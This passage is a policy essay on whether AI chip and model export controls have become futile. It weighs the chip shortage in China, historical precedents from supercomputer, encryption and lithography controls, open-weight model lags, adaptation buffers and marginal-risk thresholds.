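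Heim's view would be hard to defend if Chinese companies had idle chips while demand kept growing, or if the price of renting computing power in China fell to the American level without large imports. It would also be weakened if a country with a tenth of its rival's chips kept making as many discoveries and deploying as many agents. The low number of cards in the DeepSeek calculation is already some evidence against it. If small models become good enough for most work, extra chips will add little outside research and a few very demanding jobs.

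### Efficiency, rented chips and home-made substitutes

Chatham House's April 2026 commentary, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, takes the opposing view. It argues that smuggling makes chip controls hard to enforce, that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, and that countries now gain most from spreading AI through their economies. The commentary concedes that the controls limit China's compute, and it concludes that they won't work *alone*. It recommends adding others, such as checks on who rents computing power.

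The argument from efficiency is weaker than it looks, because the country with more chips can use the same algorithms. Spreading AI through an economy also takes chips, so Chatham House's third point partly supports Heim. Chatham House's argument from efficiency would fail if a shortage persisted while algorithms kept improving. DeepSeek's price increase in August suggests this is happening, though the company may also have raised prices to satisfy investors.

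Critics had a stronger case about rented chips, at least until recently. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the Commerce Department's units of chip performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

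If Chinese developers lose most of their rented chips in 2027, the models they release afterward will test both sides' claims. If those models are still as good and as cheap as before, Heim's side will have to explain how. If they fall behind or their prices jump, the critics will have been wrong to treat the leak as permanent. The result will probably be mixed, since developers may rent from other providers or use shell companies to hide their identity.

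Critics' boldest claim is that export controls speed up the development of substitutes that make the controls useless. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero.

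However, Beijing also closed that market, refusing most H200 deliveries after Washington reopened sales in January 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China preferred to build demand for its own chips (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). By July, shipments were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

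Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, before it stopped shipping them without giving a reason (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). So Chinese buyers still wanted American chips when both governments allowed the sales. Years of American controls may well have persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on Nvidia. If so, the controls are partly responsible for the refusals, but Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

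Different controls also affect Huawei differently. A ban on finished chips gives it customers, but controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory prevent it from serving them all. The claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is true only if the first effect outweighs the second, in which case Huawei's output should rise as a share of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects that share to fall over the next two years as foreign memory runs out. If Huawei instead reached 10 percent of Nvidia's output by 2028 using Chinese memory, that would be strong evidence for the critics. They are already right about software, since DeepSeek had much less reason to make its models run well on Huawei's chips when it could buy enough of Nvidia's.

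### Why a small model gap says little about chips

The narrow gap between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that chip controls have failed, partly because of distillation and partly because the Chinese models may have relied heavily on American chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks this may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese developers got around the controls, and the narrow gap can't show what a real shortage would have done.

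A country can also train one excellent model with a small fraction of its chips. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, for example, is five times the threshold in California's law. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 35 percent of that in practice. On paper, Horinger could finish the run in about 100 days, with 3 percent of China's estimated compute. Colossus 2 could do it in about a week. The two finished models would perform equally well on a test, but in Horinger's 100 days Colossus 2 could have trained 14 models and kept the best.

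## How earlier export controls were judged futile

Long before they restricted AI, American officials had to decide whether export controls on personal computers, supercomputers, encryption software and chipmaking tools had become pointless. The formal legal test is whether the target can get the same thing from someone else. In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford added another, which compares the most powerful computer a government can no longer control with the least powerful one that would suffice for a dangerous project.

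### The foreign-availability test

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, as they stood in June 2026, an item has to meet four criteria:

1. It is available in fact, meaning that the target country makes it or can get it from a third country.
2. It comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
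4. Its quality is comparable, which covers function, technical approach, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

For countries such as China and Russia, "enough" means a quantity that meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would not significantly increase its military potential. Goods that a partner country sells only under licence ordinarily don't count as available, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*.

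An exporter starts the process by submitting evidence, such as a foreign competitor's catalogues and sales figures. If the evidence is good enough, the Bureau opens an assessment and consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Secretary has four months to decide and five to publish the result. A positive finding normally ends the national security control, though the government can still refuse exports on foreign policy grounds. The President can keep the control, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the supply.

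Positive findings have been rare. By July 1987 the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and completed nine, only two of which led it to lift a control. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1988) that cases took 16 months on average, rather than the 90 days envisioned in the law. Commerce was also reluctant to publish a finding without the Defense Department's agreement. Congress had strengthened the procedure in 1985 to shrink the list of controlled products, but GAO told Congress two years later that the list had not shrunk.

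The Bureau's current guide for exporters includes only one decontrol case, from 2014 and 2015. In May 2026 Commerce was still planning for only two submissions, each taking about 255 hours to prepare, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability Rules*. The small number of findings does not show that most controls worked, because the government could loosen controls without using the procedure, as it did for computers.

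### Two bounds for supercomputers

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only serious makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. By the mid-1990s, manufacturers were building powerful machines out of many ordinary processors, and the US government needed a defensible way to decide which machines to keep controlling. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, who completed *Building on the Basics* (1995) in a few months.

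They argued that the policy made sense only if three premises held: some problems very important to national security required powerful computers; some countries of concern had the scientific and military means to pursue those problems; and the computers had features that made control possible, such as a high price, a large size and a small number of buyers.

To test the premises, Goodman and colleagues measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The lower bound is the level below which control is hopeless. It is the greater of two numbers, the power U of the best machine that nobody can keep track of and the power F of the best machine already available in the countries of concern:

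L = max(U, F).

Each military or intelligence use also has a minimum requirement, m, the weakest computer that can do the job usefully. A machine that takes a month to break a code may be worthless if the message matters only today. A government can deny a given use only while

m > L.

The upper bound for the licensing threshold is the smallest m above L, where L is the performance level below which exports can't be controlled and m is the level a particular use requires. If a government sets the threshold below L, it is trying to restrict exports it can't control. If it sets the threshold above the upper bound, it allows a use it could still have denied.

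L rises as ordinary machines improve, while m gradually falls as programmers find better methods, so every individual use eventually can no longer be controlled. The policy as a whole can survive as long as new uses appear that need even more computing power. This is an older form of the distinction between fixed-capability and frontier targets.

In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of weapons research uses required at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000. Both requirements were above the lower bound, so the controls were still viable. But on these projections, ordinary machines would be powerful enough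 for the first group in about 18 months and for the second around 1998.

The follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". High-performance computers had many important uses, but it had become hard to find one that a country of concern would really pursue and that a lack of computing power would severely hinder.

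### When the two tests disagreed

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the first study, by Goodman and colleagues. They had called machines uncontrollable when tracking them would cost more than government and industry would bear, but they had not calculated that cost. They also gave only a vague range, from 200 to several thousand, for how many units make a model hard to track. They examined American uses of supercomputers because the government had no systematic data on foreign uses.

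GAO then applied the foreign-availability test itself and found that Russia, China and India could not readily get computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign sources, even though the Stanford study had called machines twice as powerful uncontrollable. American companies' subsidiaries dominated overseas sales, the few Japanese and European competitors faced similar export rules, and the three countries could build only small numbers of weaker machines themselves.

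Both conclusions could be true, because they concern different ways of obtaining the machines. The Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues counted American machines that reach the target through resellers, secondhand sales or smuggling, which the foreign-availability test leaves out. Commerce sided with the Stanford study and dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War concept. GAO then pointed out that Commerce, in its own annual report, treated foreign availability as the key to setting effective controls.

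India's experience only partly supports the common claim that export controls create the substitutes that defeat them. India bought a Cray supercomputer for its weather service in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the restrictions and the cost of foreign machines, Indian institutes built their own from processors that anyone could buy, and introduced the Param 8600 in 1992. The controls had helped create a new supplier, but US officials still rated the Param series at only about 2,000 Mtops in 1998, when Japanese companies were competing to sell machines ten times as powerful.

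### A thousandfold rise in the threshold

The United States kept raising the level above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Date of change | Threshold in Mtops |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

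The table leaves out some intermediate steps. Over the whole period the threshold doubled about every 13 months, but most of the increase came in the last two years.

In 1996, the United States set separate computer export thresholds for military and civilian buyers. Officials could not explain to the General Accounting Office (GAO) why they had chosen 2,000 Mtops (million theoretical operations per second) for military buyers, when the study they relied on had found that computers below 4,000 Mtops could not be controlled. Exporters also had to determine whether a Chinese or Russian customer was military, often without the intelligence to do so. In the first 21 months, 77 high-performance computers went to China without individual licences. Computers also reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 such violations and paid $8.5 million.

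Clustering, which links many ordinary computers to work on one problem, then undermined the idea of controlling individual machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the new threshold, from parts that needed no licence. Government experts and manufacturers agreed that Mtops was no longer a valid measure, since it rated each machine alone. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said, however, that running a cluster was harder than building it, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically.

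The last increase went ahead on weak evidence. The White House told Congress that servers of about 190,000 Mtops would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO asked all ten and found that only Unisys, an American company, was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). Commerce had not done a foreign-availability study because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. Commerce had rejected a similar case from makers of chipmaking equipment, who submitted proof that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations.

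The dangerous uses also remained. The Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that computers of 10,000 Mtops or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and the new threshold was 19 times as high. Defense officials admitted that the administration had based the number on the market and on what it thought it could control. The State Department replied that the details hardly mattered because clusters could do most of the same work. The Defense Department was divided, and its intelligence agency still believed that countries of concern faced serious obstacles in building clusters. The United States gave up control because officials thought L had overtaken almost everything, but nobody had measured L properly.

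### Encryption

Encryption software is a closer precedent for model weights, because it is also a file that anyone can copy. Its strength depends partly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s, the United States readily allowed exports of mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys.

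In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers. By then the government had begun to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. The following year a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. That autumn the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

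Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries and found that at least 167 of the products used strong methods. But American exporters could not demand a foreign-availability review. When the government moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to Commerce's list in 1996, it exempted these items from the Bureau of Industry and Security's mandatory procedure for such reviews, and the exemption is still in the regulations.

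The White House announced a new policy on encryption exports in September 1999, and the rules followed in January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could export products with keys of any length to most non-government customers outside a few embargoed countries. Programmers could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

In Goodman and colleagues' terms, no threshold could have worked. The dangerous ciphers were those that American intelligence could not break, and foreign companies and free software already offered them. The controls still had an effect until the end, because most people use whatever comes with their software, and for years the international versions of American web browsers came with weak keys. A careful spy could get strong encryption, but many ordinary users and some careless criminals did not bother. That may have helped eavesdroppers,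 but it also left foreign customers of American companies exposed. Some websites still accepted the weakened "export-grade" keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

### Chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment include both a clear failure and the best example of denial that lasted. They failed for plasma etching tools, which use electrically charged gas to cut narrow, straight-sided trenches in silicon. In September 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for information about Chinese-made tools that could cut features of 65 nanometres or less in its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014). Five months later, its *Notice of Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) announced that foreign availability existed. A rule published in May (Federal Register, 2015) made the tools eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers.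 The procedure worked much as Congress intended, though only after a Chinese product was on the market.

Controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, had a very different result. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse in 2019, and ASML delivered none there over the next six years. By late 2025 a Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

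The same factors that made computers hard to control explain much of the difference. Computer makers sold thousands of machines through resellers, but ASML sells only a few dozen of these machines a year and knows where each one goes. Its engineers have to install and maintain them, so a smuggled machine would soon be of little use. A rival can't assemble one from ordinary parts, as India did with the Param, because only a few specialised suppliers make the mirrors and the light source. And because the Netherlands is cooperating, ASML's machines don't count as foreign supply under the American test. If the Dutch government stopped cooperating, the United States could do little by itself.

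Export controls have delayed China's access to the most advanced lithography machines longer than its access to the kind of chips they make. Chinese companies have printed some chips with nearly as fine features by repeating steps on older machines, which ASML continued to sell them. This method costs more and produces more defects.

### Open-weight models

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials weigh three things before they control an emerging technology: its development abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) applies these factors to AI and concludes that hardware controls bring limited benefits and that many software controls would be ineffective. But these older tests give different results for open-weight and closed models.

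A Chinese open-weight model meets three criteria of the foreign-availability test almost automatically. It comes from a non-US source, every country can obtain it, and it can be copied without limit. The only difficult criterion is comparable quality. The regulation counts any attribute relevant to the control's purpose as part of quality, so officials who want to deny access to hacking tools would have to compare the models' hacking ability, regardless of their mathematics scores.

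The test works less well for an open-weight model from an American developer. Such a model doesn't meet the requirement for a non-US source, although someone in Tehran can download it as easily as a Chinese one. Goodman and colleagues' framework handles this case better because under it a machine can be uncontrollable wherever it comes from. They allowed up to two years for a new computer to spread too widely for anyone to track, which an open-weight model does in a day.

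The best open-weight model therefore sets L for criminals and small states, unless they can steal a better one or buy access to it. For China, L also depends on the closed models of its own companies, so a policy may remain viable against criminals after it has failed against China.

### Closed models

The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the official timetable is too slow for AI. If the order had stayed in force and an assessment had begun on June 12, 2026, the day the government issued the order, the Commerce Secretary would have had until October 12 to decide and until November 12 to publish. On October 12, the Secretary could reasonably have found that no foreign model was comparable to Mythos 5 at breaking into networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in British tests, 11 days later, so the finding could have been out of date before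 it was published.

If the finding had been positive, the President could have kept the control only by negotiating with China to end the foreign supply. That would have meant asking Beijing to stop its companies from publishing model weights, which is close to the agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

Closed models fit the 1995 framework's third premise better. They are easier to control than a shipped computer because the developer never hands over the product, though resold accounts, theft and distillation weaken that control. A government can still deny access to abilities that the best closed model has and the best open-weight model lacks, but the open-weight model is only a few months behind.

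Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to double about every two and a half years, and they wanted officials to review both bounds at least once a year. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI could handle was doubling every 5.7 months. To keep the same number of reviews per doubling, officials would have to repeat the review about every ten weeks.

### AI chips

The foreign-availability procedure doesn't formally cover most AI chip controls, because it applies only to items controlled for national security, and the Bureau controls these chips mainly for regional stability, a separate legal category. The procedure's criteria are still useful for judging the controls.

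Huawei's chips come from a non-US source and China can obtain them. They trail Nvidia's less in memory speed than in arithmetic, so officials could call them comparable for running models but not for training them. Whether Huawei makes enough chips is just as debatable. Its output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, far too little for China's economy, but under the regulation the supply only has to meet China's military needs. An army that wants to run existing models may need a small share of that output, while one that depends on Chinese companies to train the world's best model needs much more than Huawei can make.

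Clustering defeated the supercomputer controls because a roomful of ordinary machines could do many of the dangerous jobs. A small group can likewise link a few gaming cards to run a published model. But training a frontier model on weaker chips takes even more chips than usual, along with the power and networking to run them together, so L remains far below m for that purpose.

### What the old tests cannot measure

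Both tests assume that officials can tell how good an item is. MTOPS was a poor measure, but it gave each machine a fixed rating. Models have no such unit, because their ranking changes with the task and with how much the user spends on it. Rating a model on a small budget would repeat the mistake that GAO found in 2000, when the rules measured computers individually even though buyers linked them together.

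The dangerous level, m, is even harder to establish. Goodman and colleagues asked weapons designers and other specialists to name the smallest computer that could do their work, then looked up its rating. Nobody can do this for a novice who uses AI to make a pathogen, because there is no known case to study. m also falls as people build better tools around models, so a model that was too weak to be dangerous when published may become dangerous later. Two officials could agree on every measurement of open-weight models and still disagree about whether to control the next closed one, if one thinks a criminal needs a model that can handle five-hour hacking tasks and the other thinks it must handle fifty-hour ones.

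## The point at which denial loses its purpose

A control on AI can fail at one purpose years before it fails at another. When a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, criminal gangs gain a permanent tool, but a rival state gains no chips. When denial becomes futile is therefore a separate question for each purpose.

| Purpose | Signal to watch | Reading that would defeat it |
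|---|---|---|
| Keep a dangerous ability from small groups for good | How good the best open-weight model is at that task, and what it costs to run | One published model that is good enough, at a price the group can pay |
| Delay the ability while defenders prepare | The lag in that ability, compared with the time defenders need | Defenders are ready before the control makes a difference, or so far from ready that it makes none |
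| Keep a rival state behind in total use of AI | The rival's usable compute, including smuggled and rented chips | Compute close to the leader's, or proof that extra compute adds little |

### Keeping an ability from small groups for good

A long lag does not help a government that wants to keep an ability from small groups permanently, because every lag ends. The policy fails as soon as one developer publishes a model that has the ability and is cheap enough for those groups to run.

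Export controls can no longer keep some hacking capabilities out of other countries' hands. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which breaks into simulated networks about as well as the best closed model did in June 2026.

To prevent such releases, governments would need every capable developer to hold back. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines, so that malicious users cannot pick the least restrictive system in either country. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, replies in the same Brookings collection that computers and biological laboratories are harder to police than nuclear sites because they lack a large, distinctive footprint. An agreement would also have to cover more developers every year as training got cheaper. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite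 a count of 29 organisations that had trained models with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-3, released only four years earlier.

Biology is less settled. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that no model then available gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Nobody has published a measured lag for this ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, so such safeguards would be a weak barrier if an open-weight model gained the ability.

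However, a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice. A government can keep screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials even after the advice is free. Lasting denial is more plausible for these physical inputs than for models.

### The adaptation buffer

If denial to small groups can't last, a government can still use the time before it fails. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

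A government can lengthen the buffer by using limited controls to delay the spread of the ability, or by improving forecasts and tests so that defenders start sooner. The second approach gains just as much time without restricting anyone. Toner favours both. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and she suggested using it to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many strains.

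Bernardi and colleagues had worked out a general scheme for such preparation a year earlier. They distinguish measures that change which AI abilities exist, or who gets them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm an ability does once it has spread. Adaptation can be avoidance, which makes the harmful use harder or riskier to attempt; defence, which keeps an attempt from succeeding; or remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. For example, to prepare for terrorists using AI to attack a power grid, governments could cooperate to detect and prosecute them, grid operators could repair their software, and hospitals could keep backup generators.

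A society adapts to a risk by repeatedly assessing it, choosing a response, and then carrying out that response and measuring whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience, and they recommend that developers release powerful models in stages to give society time to adapt. Adaptation can be very slow. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

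The lag between closed and open-weight models works as a buffer only if attackers can't use the closed model in the meantime, and some can already buy resold access. An order withholding an American model also does little to slow a Chinese developer's next release, except by making distillation harder.

### What three extra months are worth

As a simple rule, a control that lengthens the buffer is worth having when the harm averted in the added months exceeds the cost of the control.

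Suppose open-weight models lag closed models by five months and a control adds three months to that lag. Defenders start work on the day the closed model appears and need T months to finish. Attackers then have the ability for T − 5 months before the defences are complete, or T − 8 months with the control. If the figure is negative, the defenders finish before attackers get the ability.

How much harm the control averts depends on when the harm would have happened. In the table, a "month of harm" is the harm attackers would do in a month to completely unprepared targets.

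| Time defenders need | Exposure without the control | Exposure with the control | Averted if every exposed month does equal harm | Averted if harm falls steadily as defenders work | Averted if attackers do all their damage at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 months | 2 months | None | 2 months of harm | 0.3 months of harm | All of it |
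| 18 months | 13 months | 10 months | 3 months of harm | 1.9 months of harm | Nothing |

Suppose a control delays attackers by three months and costs as much as one month of harm, and that a single simultaneous attack would do more damage than that. If defenders need four months to secure their targets, the control is not worth having. If they need seven, it is worth having when every exposed month is equally harmful or when attackers strike all at once, but not when defences improve steadily, because most targets are already safe by the fifth month. If they need 18, it is worth having when harm builds up month by month, whether or not defences improve steadily, but it is useless against attackers who strike all at once, because they would still strike before the defences were ready.

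A short lag can make extra months more valuable or nearly worthless. If defenders need seven months, a control that adds three months to the lag has no benefit when the lag is already eight months, but it averts up to two months of exposure when the lag is five. If defenders need 18 months and attackers strike at once, the same control would let defenders finish before the attack when the lag is 16 months, but would not help them when it is five.

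These sums assume that the control doesn't slow the defenders. If it also denies them the model, so that they need ten months instead of seven, the exposure is two months with or without the control. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that this is the usual result, because attackers already have open-weight models and avoid closed ones, whose developers may be watching. A restriction therefore mainly hurts defenders, who are more numerous and own more chips. ORF Middle East points out that the most cyber-capable American models go to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next.

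Three months may also be more delay than most controls achieve. Z.ai's safety delay for GLM-5.3 added only two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Cutting followers off from the leaders' models altogether might add about four months, but only if every leading American company managed it.

### How long defenders needed in 2026

The five-month lag in the example is close to a real case. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. If Fasano and colleagues are right that GLM-5.3 can build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the defenders' head start lasted 143 days.

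Some defenders needed much less than 18 months. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release of Firefox. But by early November, open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. At that average pace, fixing them all would take more than four years. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent, but it makes 18 months look like a reasonable guess for software that volunteers maintain.

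A security company, VulnCheck, counts even fewer repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 flaws marked as fixed out of 26,153 findings in early September, just after the buffer ended. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 out of 37,966 two months later. But most of the findings had not reached a maintainer, so maintainers could not have acted on them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may have quietly repaired many flaws in their own products.

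Even with these corrections, repairs are clearly the bottleneck, as Aspen Digital also concludes. Another three months of searching would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares early access with a quarantine, which provides time but no cure. It calls on governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that water utilities and hospitals can use, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Companies are unlikely to do this on their own, since such customers are few, varied and short of money. Early access limited to large technology firms does little for these organisations, however long it lasts.

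Other defences depend on changing a routine. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 needed as little as 12 hours to turn Firefox's published fixes into a working attack. Firefox ships updates weekly, so attackers can have an attack ready before each new fix reaches users. Mozilla could largely close this gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which needs no new model and would also protect users from later ones. However, similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

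The harm in each exposed month is the least certain part of the calculation. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After he made this argument, there was a wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. If he is right, each month of delay prevents fairly little harm. But a few quiet weeks are weak evidence for that, because attackers also need time to adopt new tools.

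### Resilience and its critics

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that if keeping models from attackers delays them by only a few months, governments should urgently invest in resilience. Controls on models depend on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train a model, that chokepoint fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it has no other defences ready. Better software updates, rewards for reporting flaws and screening of DNA orders keep working wherever the threat comes from.

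Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated software testing. For years, free tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders adopted them so widely that they improved security. But those tools still left much of the skilled work to the attacker. GLM-5.3 diagnosed its own failed attempts on Firefox and combined several flaws into a finished attack, so the comparison may understate the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids, and accept that restricting the most advanced models might help in the short run.

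Kapoor and Narayanan also object to what lasting enforcement would require. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to make. To keep AI abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, ban the publication of some weights and restrict access to hosted services. It might eventually limit where researchers can work. They ask supporters of such controls to specify where they would stop. A government that promises to keep everyone from obtaining an ability will be under pressure to tighten its controls each time the ability gets cheaper, so the controls become more burdensome while delaying the spread for less time.

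Critics reply that society can't adapt to some harms in time. Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, argues that extraordinary government action is justified because AI's dangers emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee. Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation but warn that some damage may be permanent by the time anyone responds. Toner is pessimistic about society's ability to adapt if several new threats arrive within a few years. An engineered pathogen is the most worrying case, because a single release could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine.

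This reply is a good reason to start early and to accept some sacrifice for delay. It is a weaker reason to rely on permanent denial, because the means of causing a harm are no easier to withhold when the harm is too fast for adaptation. If those means also become cheap, neither denial nor adaptation is enough. Toner suspects the two camps are often closer than they sound, since many people who call for nonproliferation want a delay of a year or two. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much surveillance and lost access people should accept for each extra month of delay.

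### Marginal risk and the American monitoring proposal

Before restricting a model, a government has to ask what its release would add. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what is already available. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
2. The risk is greater than that from other technology, such as search engines or small AI models.
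3. The risk comes from future releases and goes beyond that from weights already public.

By this test, a new open-weight model that only equals Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking adds very little. Officials could apply the test to each release and still miss a large change. If each new model can handle tasks 20 percent longer than the last one could, no single release adds much, but four releases double the length. NTIA itself warns that the existence of one unsafe open model doesn't make it wise to publish another. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do a year earlier, would reveal the cumulative change, but it wouldn't make the earlier models easier to withdraw.

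In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out later restrictions. It proposed that the government first collect evidence about risks, then compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other measures only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Closed models would provide early warning, because open-weight models tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it.

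An example in the report's appendix shows how this decision might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much education a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If the person needs a doctorate and the law already restricts the materials heavily, the government would do nothing. If an average adult could make it with the same materials, the government would consider restricting the models. If someone with a master's degree could make it with unrestricted materials, the government could restrict either the models or the materials.

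The proposal depends on open models staying well behind closed ones. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told NTIA that open models were about a year and a half behind. By July 2026, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking. NTIA's study took nine months from the President's order to publication. A government that began a similar study when closed models gained a new hacking ability would probably finish after open models had it too. Monitoring can still work if officials choose the thresholds and responses beforehand and test closed models before their release.

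NTIA recommended thresholds but gave no figures. Neither Toner, Bernardi and colleagues nor Kapoor and Narayanan propose a number of months, a price or a training cost at which denial should end. Existing legal thresholds, such as 10^26 training operations, determine which models a rule covers, not when the rule has stopped working. The closest precedent is the pair of bounds that Stanford researchers calculated for supercomputers in 1995. A single number for all cases would make little sense, because a five-month lag gives Mozilla plenty of time but is far too short for a volunteer with hundreds of reports to check.

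### Keeping a rival state behind

If export controls are meant to keep a rival state behind in total use of AI, how far its models lag the leader's matters much less, because a rival with an equally good model still needs chips to run it widely and to train the next one. The relevant measure is the rival's usable compute from all sources as a share of the leader's.

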